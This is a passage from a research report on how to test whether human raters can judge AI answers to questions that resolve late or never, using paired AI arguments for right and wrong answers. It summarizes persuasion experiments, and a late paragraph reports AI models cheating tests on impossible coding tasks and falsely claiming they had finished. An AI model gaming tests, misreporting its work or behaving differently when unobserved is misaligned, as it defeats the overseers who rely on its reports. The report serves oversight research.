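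The module was also very short, and five results are weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. If a specialist correctly gives each of five trials a 40% chance of success, there is about a one-in-three chance that at most one will succeed. The specialist might then conclude that 40% was too optimistic and make worse forecasts afterwards.

The specialists also had little calibration error to correct. If the calibration index is the calibration error defined earlier, perfect calibration would have improved the Brier score by only about 0.01. Any larger gain would have required better discrimination, and it seems unlikely that specialists could learn which treatments work from five examples.

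The specialists went straight from the module to the ongoing trials, without first judging a second set of completed trials that could have shown whether the module had taught them anything.

The study also shows how much a control group matters. The untrained oncologists described earlier had a Brier score of 0.29 and could barely tell successful trials from unsuccessful ones. If Doussau and colleagues had trained all their specialists and compared them with those oncologists, the module would have seemed to improve the score by 0.08. But their untrained specialists did nearly as well as the trained ones, so almost all of that difference must have come from the particular trials and specialists.

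### A course that helped with unresolved questions

A more encouraging result comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team randomly assigned volunteers to either a training course of less than an hour or no training. The volunteers then spent months forecasting events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

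The course changed from year to year, but it mostly taught general principles for judging probabilities. Forecasters learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average independent evidence, and to adjust their forecasts by an appropriate amount when news arrived. They also learned about common biases and the difference between calibration and discrimination. Later versions added advice on politics, such as working out what the most powerful people involved want.

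Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four tournaments. The improvement was 10 or 11% in the first year, depending on the version of the course, then 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three. Chang and colleagues use the original Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. On this report's scale of 0 to 1, the improvements are about 0.01 to 0.025 for yes-or-no questions.

These numbers are compatible with the cancer study, whose interval includes all of them. The tournaments had 100 to 150 questions a year and hundreds of forecasters, so they could detect effects that 25 drug trials could not.

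The tournaments are good evidence that training can help on questions that nobody can answer yet, but they don't show that practice on questions with known answers carries over to them. The course taught principles, with some short quizzes in later years, and didn't have people practise judging answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. The researchers also didn't compare the two groups on questions with known answers, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated. And the volunteers made their own forecasts, while a rater has to judge someone else's forecast with a persuasive argument attached, which may take different skills.

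It isn't clear which part of the course helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used. Those who said they had looked at similar past events made more accurate forecasts, but this may be because careful people are more likely to look at them. The advice on politics had no detectable connection with accuracy. In the first year, some volunteers took a different course on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, and it helped about as much as the one on probability. Both courses warned about biases, which may be what helped. The control group took no course, so possibly any course would have helped by making volunteers take the task more seriously.

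### Choosing questions and choosing when to answer

Volunteers in the tournaments chose which questions to answer and when. Chang and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question by comparing every forecaster's score with the average score on that question. This corrects for forecasters choosing easy questions, but not for their skill at choosing questions they know more about than others do. In the third year, the course explicitly taught forecasters how to choose such questions.

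Timing may matter more, because the researchers averaged a forecaster's score over only the days on which the forecaster had a prediction in place. On a question that stays open for 100 days, someone who first answers on day 90 is scored only on the last ten days, when the outcome is often much clearer. Trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question, for example 4.27 against 1.90 in the third year. In the first year, these extra forecasts seem to have accounted for about a sixth of the benefit of training.

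The analysis also left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer in a year, so dropout could have biased the comparison in the way described earlier. The results were weaker among newcomers, who had not yet decided whether to return for another year. Trained newcomers did 10%, 3% and 7% better than untrained ones in the second, third and fourth years, but no difference was statistically significant. The groups were small, however, with 44 to 119 people in each. Veterans may have benefited more because they had taken the course more than once, or because the people who gained least from it had left.

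*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes the first two tournaments using a statistical model that tries to separate forecasting ability from strategic choices about what to forecast and when. Once the model accounted for those choices, the effects of training and of working in teams became much smaller, disappeared, or in some cases reversed.

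In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, disagrees with the critics and argues that knowing which questions to answer, and when, is part of being a good forecaster. To settle the matter, Mellers proposed a joint study with them in which everyone would forecast the same events during the same period.

Mellers has a reasonable point about forecasters, since an analyst who knows which subjects to avoid is more useful than one who doesn't. But raters usually judge whatever answers they receive, and in the test proposed here they all have the same lock time. If the course worked mainly by improving people's choice of questions and timing, it would do little for raters.

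Researchers planning a test of raters should therefore probably expect an advantage of 0.02 or less on delayed questions, unless their course is much longer or better suited to the task. Detecting an advantage that small would take many more than the 165 questions calculated earlier for an advantage of 0.04.

### Sports forecasts and AI-written text

In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) gave people automated feedback on their calibration and had them predict baseball games whose results nobody yet knew. The trained group became less confident than an untrained group. In a second experiment, with a modified version of blackjack, confidence also fell, which reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The benefit was less clear for baseball, the more realistic forecasting task.

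In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students forecast 52 American college football games over 11 weeks. A more challenging version of the training, which took less than half an hour, modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores. The training included nothing specific to football, so this is some of the best evidence that practice in one area can improve forecasts in another. However, the study was exploratory and matched similar students afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say they know of no earlier study with similar results.

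Neither study involved AI. In the nearest recent experiment with AI output, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts and had to say which one an AI had written. Those who were told the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. Several participants, all in the group without feedback, were consistently wrong, presumably because they relied on a mistaken idea of how AI writes.

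So people can quickly learn something about AI output from an answer key. But they were judging who wrote a text, not whether it was correct, and they were trained and tested on the same kind of pair. A rater who has learned to recognise one model's style might do no better with another model's, or with an argument about next quarter's profits.

The table compares the training and results of these studies. Only the last four tested people on outcomes that were still unknown.

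| Study | Training | Test items | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | 3 or 11 sessions of 200 judgements, with feedback | Other probability tasks | Same people before training | Modest carry-over to several tasks, none to two |
| Babadimas and colleagues | Written feedback on general-knowledge ranges | Petroleum engineering questions | 29 students without feedback | Better than before training, no better than controls |
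| Kelly and Mandel | Online course of 3–4 hours | Ranges and true-or-false statements about city populations | None | Ranges improved, but underconfidence on statements increased |
| *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* | Feedback after each pair of texts | More pairs of the same kind | Participants without feedback | 65.1% correct against 55.4% |
| Doussau and colleagues | Feedback on 5 completed cancer trials | 25 ongoing trials | Randomly assigned, no module | Brier score 0.21 against 0.22, no clear benefit |
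| Chang and colleagues | Under an hour on reasoning principles | 100–150 world events a year, chosen by the forecaster | Randomly assigned, no training | Brier scores 6–12% better, but critics dispute the cause |
| Stone and colleagues | Automated feedback on calibration | Baseball games and modified blackjack | Untrained group | Lower confidence in both, clearly better calibration only in blackjack |
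| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Generic app, under 30 minutes | 52 college football games | Matched comparison of students | Modestly better calibration and Brier scores |

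## Testing whether raters resist confident, fluent and wrong AI answers

The courses described so far mostly taught people to question their own confidence. Raters also have to question confident answers from AI systems, which can argue for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one. A test-maker who has an answer key can plant wrong answers among the right ones and see which raters accept them. This is impossible with delayed questions, because nobody knows which answers are wrong when the raters judge them.

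The researchers could wait to see which of the AI's own answers turn out to be wrong. But a good AI might give only a few wrong answers, probably to the hardest questions. If raters then accepted fewer wrong answers than right ones, the difference might come from the questions rather than from anything the raters noticed in the arguments.

### Arguing both sides of each question

The solution is to have the AI write an argument for each of the two possible answers. One must be wrong, even though nobody knows which yet. For the question about Oakline, the imaginary furniture chain, the steps would be as follows.

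1. Give the AI system the same documents twice. Ask it once to argue that operating profit rose by more than 4%, and once to argue that it didn't, with the same instructions about length and style.
2. Have people outside the test score both arguments for fluency and confidence, and rewrite or drop any pair that doesn't match.
3. For each rater and question, choose at random which argument the rater sees. No rater sees both.
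4. Ask for the probability that the AI's answer is correct, and lock it.
5. When Oakline publishes its accounts, label one argument right and the other wrong.

The right and wrong arguments then concern the same questions. They should match in style but not in strength of evidence, because a good rater should notice which evidence is stronger.

The AI should use only true facts from the documents. If it could invent facts, such as Oakline opening twenty new shops, a careful rater could catch them by checking the documents. That would test fact-checking, which doesn't need a delayed question. A one-sided selection of true facts is harder to detect.

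A few raters in each group should see the question and documents without any argument. Suppose they give a 50% chance that profit rose by more than 4%, while raters who read the argument for a rise say 70% and those who read the argument against it say 35%. The choice of argument then shifted estimates by 35 percentage points. The researchers can calculate this that evening, and they may find that trained raters move less. But they can't tell whether those raters resisted the wrong arguments in particular until the accounts are published.

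The rating form should make it easy to say "I can't tell", which would count as 50%. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who could consult an AI system were less willing to decline to answer than people who couldn't, even when the advice was wrong.

Paired arguments are somewhat artificial because the AI wrote them on request and half of them are always right, whatever the AI's usual accuracy. The researchers should tell both groups this, and should keep the AI's own unedited answers as a separate set and score it separately.

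### Changing the tone without changing the conclusion

Confidence, polish and correctness may go together in ordinary AI answers, so it is hard to tell which one a rater is responding to. The researchers can separate them by writing several versions of each argument. A confident version might read "Oakline's profit clearly rose by more than 4%, as the strong January orders show." A hedged one might read "Oakline's profit probably rose by more than 4%, since January orders look strong." A polished version would use well-organised paragraphs, while a rough one would make the same points in clumsy, repetitive paragraphs. Two conclusions, two tones and two levels of polish make eight versions of each question, and each rater sees one at random.

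Because tone is assigned at random, a confident version is no more likely to be right than a hedged one. If raters on average give confident versions a 68% chance of being right and hedged versions 58%, the ten-point difference is due to tone alone. A course that reduced the difference to three points would have taught raters to mostly ignore tone.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a course, or whether people earned more than a certain income. Participants saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. They followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but their decisions were no more accurate. Extremely persuasive explanations had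 no further effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

The extreme explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment didn't vary confidence alone. To avoid this, the test-maker could write each argument once, have an AI system change only the tone, and ask a person to check that the facts and length haven't changed. Length matters because, in the study by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, longer explanations made people more confident.

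### How often people follow an AI to a wrong answer

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published experiment to paired arguments, an online quiz with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions. Most discussed each question by chat with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders could win bonuses.

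Participants followed Claude towards wrong answers 45.7% of the time and human persuaders 35.4% of the time. They followed Claude towards right answers 88.6% of the time and human persuaders 85.1% of the time. Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one.

About a third of the questions were forecasts for two weeks ahead, such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day of the quiz. Nobody knew the answers yet, so Schoenegger and colleagues counted a forecast as "right" if it continued the trend of the previous two weeks, which it did on 14 of the 18 questions. Claude had slightly different instructions, which were to treat the answer it judged most likely as correct. The overall results hardly changed when the researchers had Claude classify the direction of persuasion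 afterwards.

The 45.7% therefore only approximates the share of cases in which people accepted an answer from Claude that proved wrong. The published averages with and without forecasts also allow a rough estimate for the forecasts alone.

| Questions | Followed Claude to the "right" answer | Followed Claude to the "wrong" answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and similar | 94% | 40% | 54 points |
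| Forecasts (estimated) | 78% | 57% | 21 points |

The same calculation for human persuaders gives about 76% and 50% on forecasts. Part of the drop in the gap comes from using the trend as a stand-in for the answer. If the four questions that broke the trend were otherwise typical, the mislabelling would have shrunk the true gap to 1 − 2 × 4/18 = 0.56 of its size. Correcting for this raises the gap from 21 points to about 37, still well below 54. People seem to have been worse at telling good arguments from bad when they couldn't already know the answer.

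Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a set of experiments with psychology students and reasoning questions. In the first conversation, about a question the student felt very sure of, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. True arguments had no advantage on the questions students felt least sure of, and in the first experiment they persuaded 76% of students while false ones persuaded 82%. Many raters may feel similarly unsure about delayed questions, so even the better untrained raters might accept right and wrong arguments about equally often.

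These studies used old models. Even the one that Jones and colleagues published in November 2026 used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has withdrawn. A follow-up to the quiz replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. In that follow-up, DeepSeek v3 lowered people's accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers. Current models can probably write better arguments for wrong answers, so a new test should measure how persuasive they are instead of relying on these results.

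### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Quiz questions are short, but a rater of technical work may have to judge a whole research proposal. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed 43 proposals for research on language models until the results were in. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of them, and human experts wrote the other 19. Expert reviewers first scored the proposals from 1 to 10, including on how effective the methods would probably be. Then 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned proposal, and new reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

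| Mean score for effectiveness | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human-written ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The first reviewers clearly preferred the AI's ideas, but that preference disappeared in the scores given after the experiments. The human ideas then scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the first reviewers weren't very good at picking out the best individual ideas either.

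Different people scored the two stages, and the second group may have been stricter. But strictness should have lowered the scores of the human ideas too, so it doesn't easily explain why effectiveness scores fell so far only for the AI's ideas. In six of the AI's projects, researchers had replaced a planned evaluation by people with a cheaper automatic one. Leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusion.

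A larger problem is that the "outcome" is itself a rating. The second reviewers had real results, but they too were reading a paper and could have been impressed by the wrong things. The study also doesn't show that fluent writing caused the high early scores. The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, reviewers noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak results.

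A test of raters could avoid both problems by asking about a measurement, such as whether a method will beat a named alternative by at least two points on a named benchmark. The AI would write one argument that the method will do so and another that it won't. The expense is harder to avoid. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the 43 projects cost about $114,000 in wages and completion bonuses, not counting computing and reviews. That many projects would supply about a quarter of the 165 questions needed in the earlier example.

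### Telling better judgement from blanket distrust

A course can make raters reject more wrong answers simply by making them reject more of everything. To detect this, the researchers have to compare how often raters accept right arguments with how often they accept wrong ones. Let R be the share of right arguments that raters accept, meaning that they give them more than a 50% chance, and W the share of wrong arguments that they accept. If a share s of the arguments are right, then

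share of correct judgements = sR + (1 − s)(1 − W).

With paired arguments, s is 1/2, so this becomes 1/2 + (R − W)/2, which depends only on the difference between R and W. In the invented results below, both courses reduce acceptance of wrong arguments from 50% to 30%.

| | Untrained | After a course that teaches distrust | After a course that improves judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right arguments accepted (R) | 70% | 50% | 70% |
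| Wrong arguments accepted (W) | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Gap (R − W) | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Correct judgements on paired arguments | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Correct judgements if the AI is right 90% of the time | 68% | 52% | 70% |
| Correct judgements if the AI is right 30% of the time | 56% | 64% | 70% |

If the test contained only wrong answers, the two courses would look equally good. The paired arguments show that the first course taught raters no judgement. As with the cautious raters described earlier, the distrust it taught helps only when the AI is usually wrong.

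The gap also reduces the effect of luck in the outcomes. If trained raters are merely more cautious, they will accept both arguments about Oakline less often, and the gap will stay about the same whichever argument proves right.

This works less well when raters accept nearly everything. Suppose untrained raters accept 95% of right arguments and 80% of wrong ones. A course makes them stricter, so they accept only half of the wrong ones, but they are no better at telling right arguments from wrong ones. If their impressions of right and wrong arguments follow two bell curves of equal width, they will now accept about 79% of the right ones. The gap has grown from 15 points to 29 only because the raters became stricter. The researchers should therefore also calculate discrimination (AUC) from the full probabilities, which in this example would stay at about 0.71.

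Existing experiments show both kinds of change. Marusich and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, especially when they saw only its prediction. Explanations made people follow it more often in both cases, and the increase was at least as large when it was wrong, which suggests blanket trust, the opposite of blanket distrust. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, quiz takers followed the AI less often towards wrong answers as the quiz went on, but about as often towards right ones. However, they received no training and could probably tell that the AI was wrong on some of the trivia. Both findings come from exploratory analyses.

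### Training people to distrust confidence

AI systems tend to express a lot of confidence, so a course might show raters many confident answers that turned out to be wrong. In the quiz, human persuaders used hedging words such as "maybe" about 40% more often than the AI models did. Claude's heavier use of words like "absolutely" and "definitely" statistically accounted for part of its advantage.

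Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest what could go wrong. In one, 420 students each used an AI assistant five times. The assistant gave some students the right answer the first four times and gave others the wrong one. On the fifth question, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. The table shows what share of the students who had full conversations with the assistant changed to the wrong answer.

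| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference. Feedback protected the students whose assistant had been wrong, but it seems to have made the others easier to mislead. The same pattern appeared at lower rates (25% against 6%) when students who received feedback saw only a one-line hint with no argument. They had apparently learned how far to trust the source, which doesn't require learning to judge its arguments.

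Raters could learn the same lesson from an answer key. They may learn to reject confident answers if most of those in the course are wrong, or to accept them if most are right. Paired arguments would help here too, if the course used past questions and made the confident and hedged versions each right half the time, so that raters could improve only by reading the arguments. Another of the experiments offers a little evidence for this. True arguments had a larger advantage over false ones after an assistant had been right half the time than after it had always been wrong, at least in how far they shifted students' confidence, but each group had only about 40 students.

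Overconfident advice can also be useful. The experiment with 991 people mentioned earlier is from *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024). In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities, such as a stock index and the number of refugees who would cross the Mediterranean in December. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that was told to follow good forecasting practice. Others had the same model, but it was told to take extreme positions, ignore how often similar things had happened, and hide its bias. A control group had a weaker model that wouldn't make forecasts.

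| Average error (lower is better) | All six questions | Without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Careful assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Over all six questions, the overconfident assistant helped about as much as the careful one. But the careful assistant was clearly better when a question about the bitcoin network's computing power was left out. Many people may have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin.

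The overconfident assistant helped largely by preventing wild guesses. Excluding the bitcoin question, its users' median error averaged 0.28, compared with 0.15 in the control group, so it seems to have made typical forecasts worse. The experiment had no group without AI and didn't separate the effect of a confident tone from that of bad advice. Its results are a reason not to assume that people are better off ignoring a confident AI, but they can't show how much people should trust one.

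Whether raters should ignore an AI's tone depends on whether its confident answers are right more often than its hedged ones. Suppose half of an AI system's answers are confident and half are hedged, and that 80% of the confident ones and 55% of the hedged ones are right. A rater who assigns those two probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.204. A rater who has learned to ignore tone and assigns every answer 67.5% scores 0.219, which is worse by about 0.016. That could cancel most of the 0.02 improvement that a good training course might produce.

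Researchers can't detect this loss with paired arguments, because the tone is assigned at random. They need to sort the AI's own unedited answers by tone before the outcomes arrive. If its confident answers are right more often than its hedged ones, the course should teach raters how much more often, and the researchers should repeat the check whenever the developer changes the model. Otherwise, raters should learn to ignore the tone.

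## Judging whether delayed questions can stand in for questions that never resolve

Delayed questions show how well raters judge answers that nobody can check yet. The researchers need a further assumption to conclude anything about answers that nobody will ever check, and that assumption is much more believable for some questions than for others.

### The stand-in assumption

The assumption is that raters are as accurate on questions that never resolve as on those that do, when the questions are alike in subject, format, difficulty and available evidence. Accuracy here means how close an answer is to a fact that exists even if nobody will learn it. For example, a shop whose 1987 accounts burned still made a definite profit or loss that year.

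Researchers who only want to know whether training helps need to assume only that the trained group's advantage is the same on both kinds of question, even if the scores themselves differ. Suppose the control and trained groups average Brier scores of 0.27 and 0.24 on delayed questions, and would average 0.32 and 0.29 on similar never-resolving questions if anyone could score them. Both groups do worse on the never-resolving questions, but training improves the score by 0.03 on both kinds. Delayed questions would give a wrong estimate of the benefit if some difference between the two kinds of question affected one group's scores more than the other's.

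Nobody can directly check whether raters do as well on questions that never resolve as on delayed ones, because the check would need the missing answers. No check is needed, though, when chance alone decides which questions resolve. Suppose a laboratory lists 300 experiments it could run, has raters judge an AI's prediction for each one, and then runs 100 chosen by lottery. The other 200 never resolve. Because the 100 were chosen at random, the raters' accuracy on them is a fair estimate of their accuracy on the other 200.

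Most never-resolving questions could never have entered such a lottery. Something prevents an answer, and it may also change how well people judge the question. The researchers can still test parts of the assumption:

- They can compare how much effort raters put into each kind of question in the mixed pool described earlier.
- They can ask people outside the test to guess which questions will resolve. If these people do no better than chance, the raters probably can't tell either.
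- They can vary one difference at a time among questions that do resolve. If never-resolving questions tend to be vaguer, for example, they can measure the trained group's advantage on precise and vague delayed questions.

These checks would all miss a weakness that appears only when the answer is permanently out of reach.

### Precise questions about the near future

Test-makers choose questions that will resolve clearly and soon. The organisers of the tournaments in which the Good Judgment Project competed picked questions that they expected to resolve quickly and thought had a 10 to 90% chance of a "yes" (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022, *False Dichotomy Alert*). Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept that nobody has tested whether the project's methods of selecting and training forecasters work for very rare events, and they see statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as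 events become rarer.

The Brier score is also a poor guide to judgements about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and a rater says 5%, the error adds only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 to the expected score. A developer deciding whether an AI system is safe to release might care a great deal about that fivefold error.

Everyday questions are messier than test questions. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* compares the carefully written questions in an academic forecasting study with the forecasts that staff there make when recommending grants. Most of the staff's forecasts are imprecise, because the things that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible to state precisely. Staff also write them quickly and rarely have a clear base rate (the frequency of similar events) to start from. These differences suggest that the staff's forecasts are less accurate than the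 study's, other things being equal. Much of what raters judge is probably closer to the grant forecasts than to the study's questions.

The best reply is that vague wording makes judging harder for everyone, so it needn't reduce the trained group's advantage. Researchers can test this with vague questions that do resolve. Raters might judge an AI's claim that Oakline, the imaginary furniture chain, "had a strong winter". Before the session, the researchers would set a definition of "strong", such as profit growth above the median of twenty similar chains, and hide it from the raters. Raters who understood the word differently would lose points, which would add noise to both groups' scores. If the trained group kept its advantage, vagueness would be much less worrying.

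Questions about unpublished experiments and small companies can also replace questions about famous public events. But a question about the next quarter will not resemble one about the next century, however it is worded.

### Base rates and errors

A rater can predict fairly well whether a company's profits will rise by knowing how often profits rise, without following the AI's argument. But to check a proof, the rater has to find any step that doesn't follow, and knowing that most proofs are sound doesn't help with that. A course could therefore improve forecasts without making raters better at judging arguments, or the reverse.

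In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, people's ratings of forecasters' written explanations correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the explanation's word count, which was essentially unrelated to accuracy. Luck in the outcomes would weaken any correlation with accuracy, but it can't fully account for the low figure, because an automated measure of the same explanations correlated with accuracy at 0.23.

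The raters' scores correlated more strongly with accuracy when they were used to judge forecasters (0.40) rather than individual forecasts. Low ratings also predicted accuracy better than high ones, so people may find it easier to recognise bad reasoning than to tell good reasoning from excellent reasoning. That is mildly encouraging for a course on finding errors, but the weaker correlation for individual forecasts shows that an outcome is a noisy test of a single argument.

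Some evidence suggests that the skills overlap. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave reasoning problems to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. One problem was to choose which stolen records would best reveal which of two teams had ordered a missile strike. Another was to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Superforecasters matched or beat the other groups on these and other tasks. However, earlier research had found that superforecasters were more intelligent and open-minded than the average forecaster, which could explain why they did well on everything. A short course wouldn't necessarily improve performance as broadly.

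To narrow the gap, researchers can choose delayed questions whose answers depend on whether the AI made an error. The AI could write a mathematical proof, and after the lock time a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step) could check a formal version of it. Or the AI could write software, and raters could judge whether it will pass tests that nobody has written yet. As before, researchers should tell both groups how often the AI usually succeeds. These questions still leave out arguments that no program can check, but answering them is closer to judging an argument than answering questions about profits is.

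### Answers that nobody will check

People may take less care when nobody will score them. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to forecast things such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. They told 423 people, chosen at random, that the five most accurate would win $100, and told 433 others that they would not be scored and the $100 prizes would go to random participants. The typical person in the scored group was about 0.2 standard deviations more accurate and spent slightly longer on the survey (41 minutes against 37).

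All these questions resolved, so the experiment measured the effect of expecting a score, not of a missing answer. Members of a third group could win prizes for matching an expert panel's forecasts, and on the main measure they did about as well as those who expected to be scored against the outcomes. People seem to need some form of accountability, but it can come from something other than the real answer.

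A mixed pool should therefore keep raters careful during the test, but the developer would have to keep scoring some of their work afterwards. Otherwise, the test would measure how well raters judge when they expect to be checked, but they would know that nobody was checking the ratings that matter.

The AI system's answers may change too, which is harder to deal with. Developers can train an AI on outcomes when they exist, but for questions that never resolve, they may have only people's approval to train on. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval concentrates an AI's remaining mistakes in the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. A rater could be equally skilled on both kinds of question and still accept more wrong answers on those that never resolve, because the mistakes would be harder to spot.

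They also note that AI systems seem to behave worse on harder tasks. On an impossible coding task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said 29% of the time that it had finished. Newer models have since replaced both, and results from coding may not carry over to forecasting. But a question that nobody can settle may lead to similar behavior, since the honest response is often that the evidence doesn't support an answer.

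Researchers can test whether an AI answers differently when it expects its answers to be checked. They could ask it the same delayed questions, telling it half the time that someone will compare its answer with the published accounts and half the time that nobody will. Once the accounts are out, they can compare how often each set of answers was right and how often raters accepted the wrong ones. The paired arguments described in the previous section also help, because they expose raters to deliberate arguments for wrong answers. Neither method can reproduce the effect of long training on approval alone, so they only partly address this objection.

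### Questions about values

Some questions ask what matters or what someone ought to do. In an example from Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, analysts must decide when to raise an alarm about a possible threat. The table shows roughly how many false alarms analysts at two skill levels would have to tolerate. The figures are hypothetical but loosely based on ordinary forecasters and superforecasters.

| Share of real threats that set off an alarm | Harmless cases that also set off an alarm, less skilled analyst | Harmless cases that also set off an alarm, more skilled analyst |
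|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 84% | 67% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

Training might make the less skilled analyst as good as the more skilled one, and delayed questions could measure that improvement. They couldn't show which row to choose, because whether catching 99% of threats is worth a false alarm in 90% of harmless cases depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Most practical questions about values also depend on facts. Whether a town should stop its only furniture shop from closing depends partly on how many people would lose their jobs and how far customers would have to drive. An AI's claims about those effects can be checked later, so it makes sense to ask raters about them separately. That leaves the question of how much jobs and convenience matter compared with the owner's freedom to close. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers.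 If they don't, it is meaningless to assume that delayed questions can stand in for them. Even if they do, no later announcement will reveal the answers.

### Sorting the questions

The table gives a verdict on five kinds of never-resolving question.

| Kind of question | Example | Best delayed stand-in | How well it represents the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost historical facts | How much profit did a shop make in 1987, if its accounts burned? | Profits of similar shops whose archives will soon open | Well |
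| Counterfactuals | Would a chain have sold more sofas if it had offered free delivery? | Unreleased results of randomised trials at similar chains | Fairly well if such trials exist, otherwise poorly |
| Distant futures | How many people will pandemics kill in the next century? | The same question about the next year or five years | Poorly, and worse with distance |
| Hidden causes | Did profit rise because of a new manager or because a rival closed? | Predictions on which the two explanations disagree | Poorly |
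| Judgements of value | Should a town stop its only furniture shop from closing? | Questions about the facts involved | Not at all for the value itself |

Lost facts are ordinary facts that lack a record. Researchers who studied old forecasts for Open Philanthropy ran into several. In 1967, someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. The researchers found two sources for the true number, but the figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 or over. In 1980, someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had figures only for other years. Such questions aren't much harder to judge than similar ones with good records.

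Records don't vanish at random. Shops that go bankrupt probably lose their accounts more often than shops that survive, so a rater who scores well on surviving archives might be too optimistic about shops whose records were lost.

Predictions about what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and what will happen if it doesn't, can be poor stand-ins for counterfactual questions about the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of a law requiring face masks during the pandemic. Governments are more likely to pass such a law when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still correctly expect more deaths if the law passes than if it doesn't.

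The same could happen with free delivery, if chains offer it when their sales are already falling. A rater who knew this could do well on questions about which chains will sell more, without being able to judge how free delivery affects sales. A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides which shops offer free delivery. But nobody can run a trial on a single historical event, for example to find out whether a war would have broken out without a particular assassination.

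When causes are hidden, a correct prediction can come from a wrong explanation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the country has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of building the bomb. The other reverses these two probabilities. Both forecasts come to 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, so both people will get the same Brier score, although their explanations differ sharply.

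Important questions about AI safety are often of this kind, including the earlier example of what safety experiments imply about an AI system that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter. Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as a reason for caution about such judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only decades later, after experiments and new theory forced them to.

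Asking about outcomes that the explanations predict differently helps a little. If a rival's closure raised the retailer's profit, profit should fall again when a new rival opens nearby. But several explanations may predict the same fall, and a rater could get every such prediction right and still be wrong about the manager.

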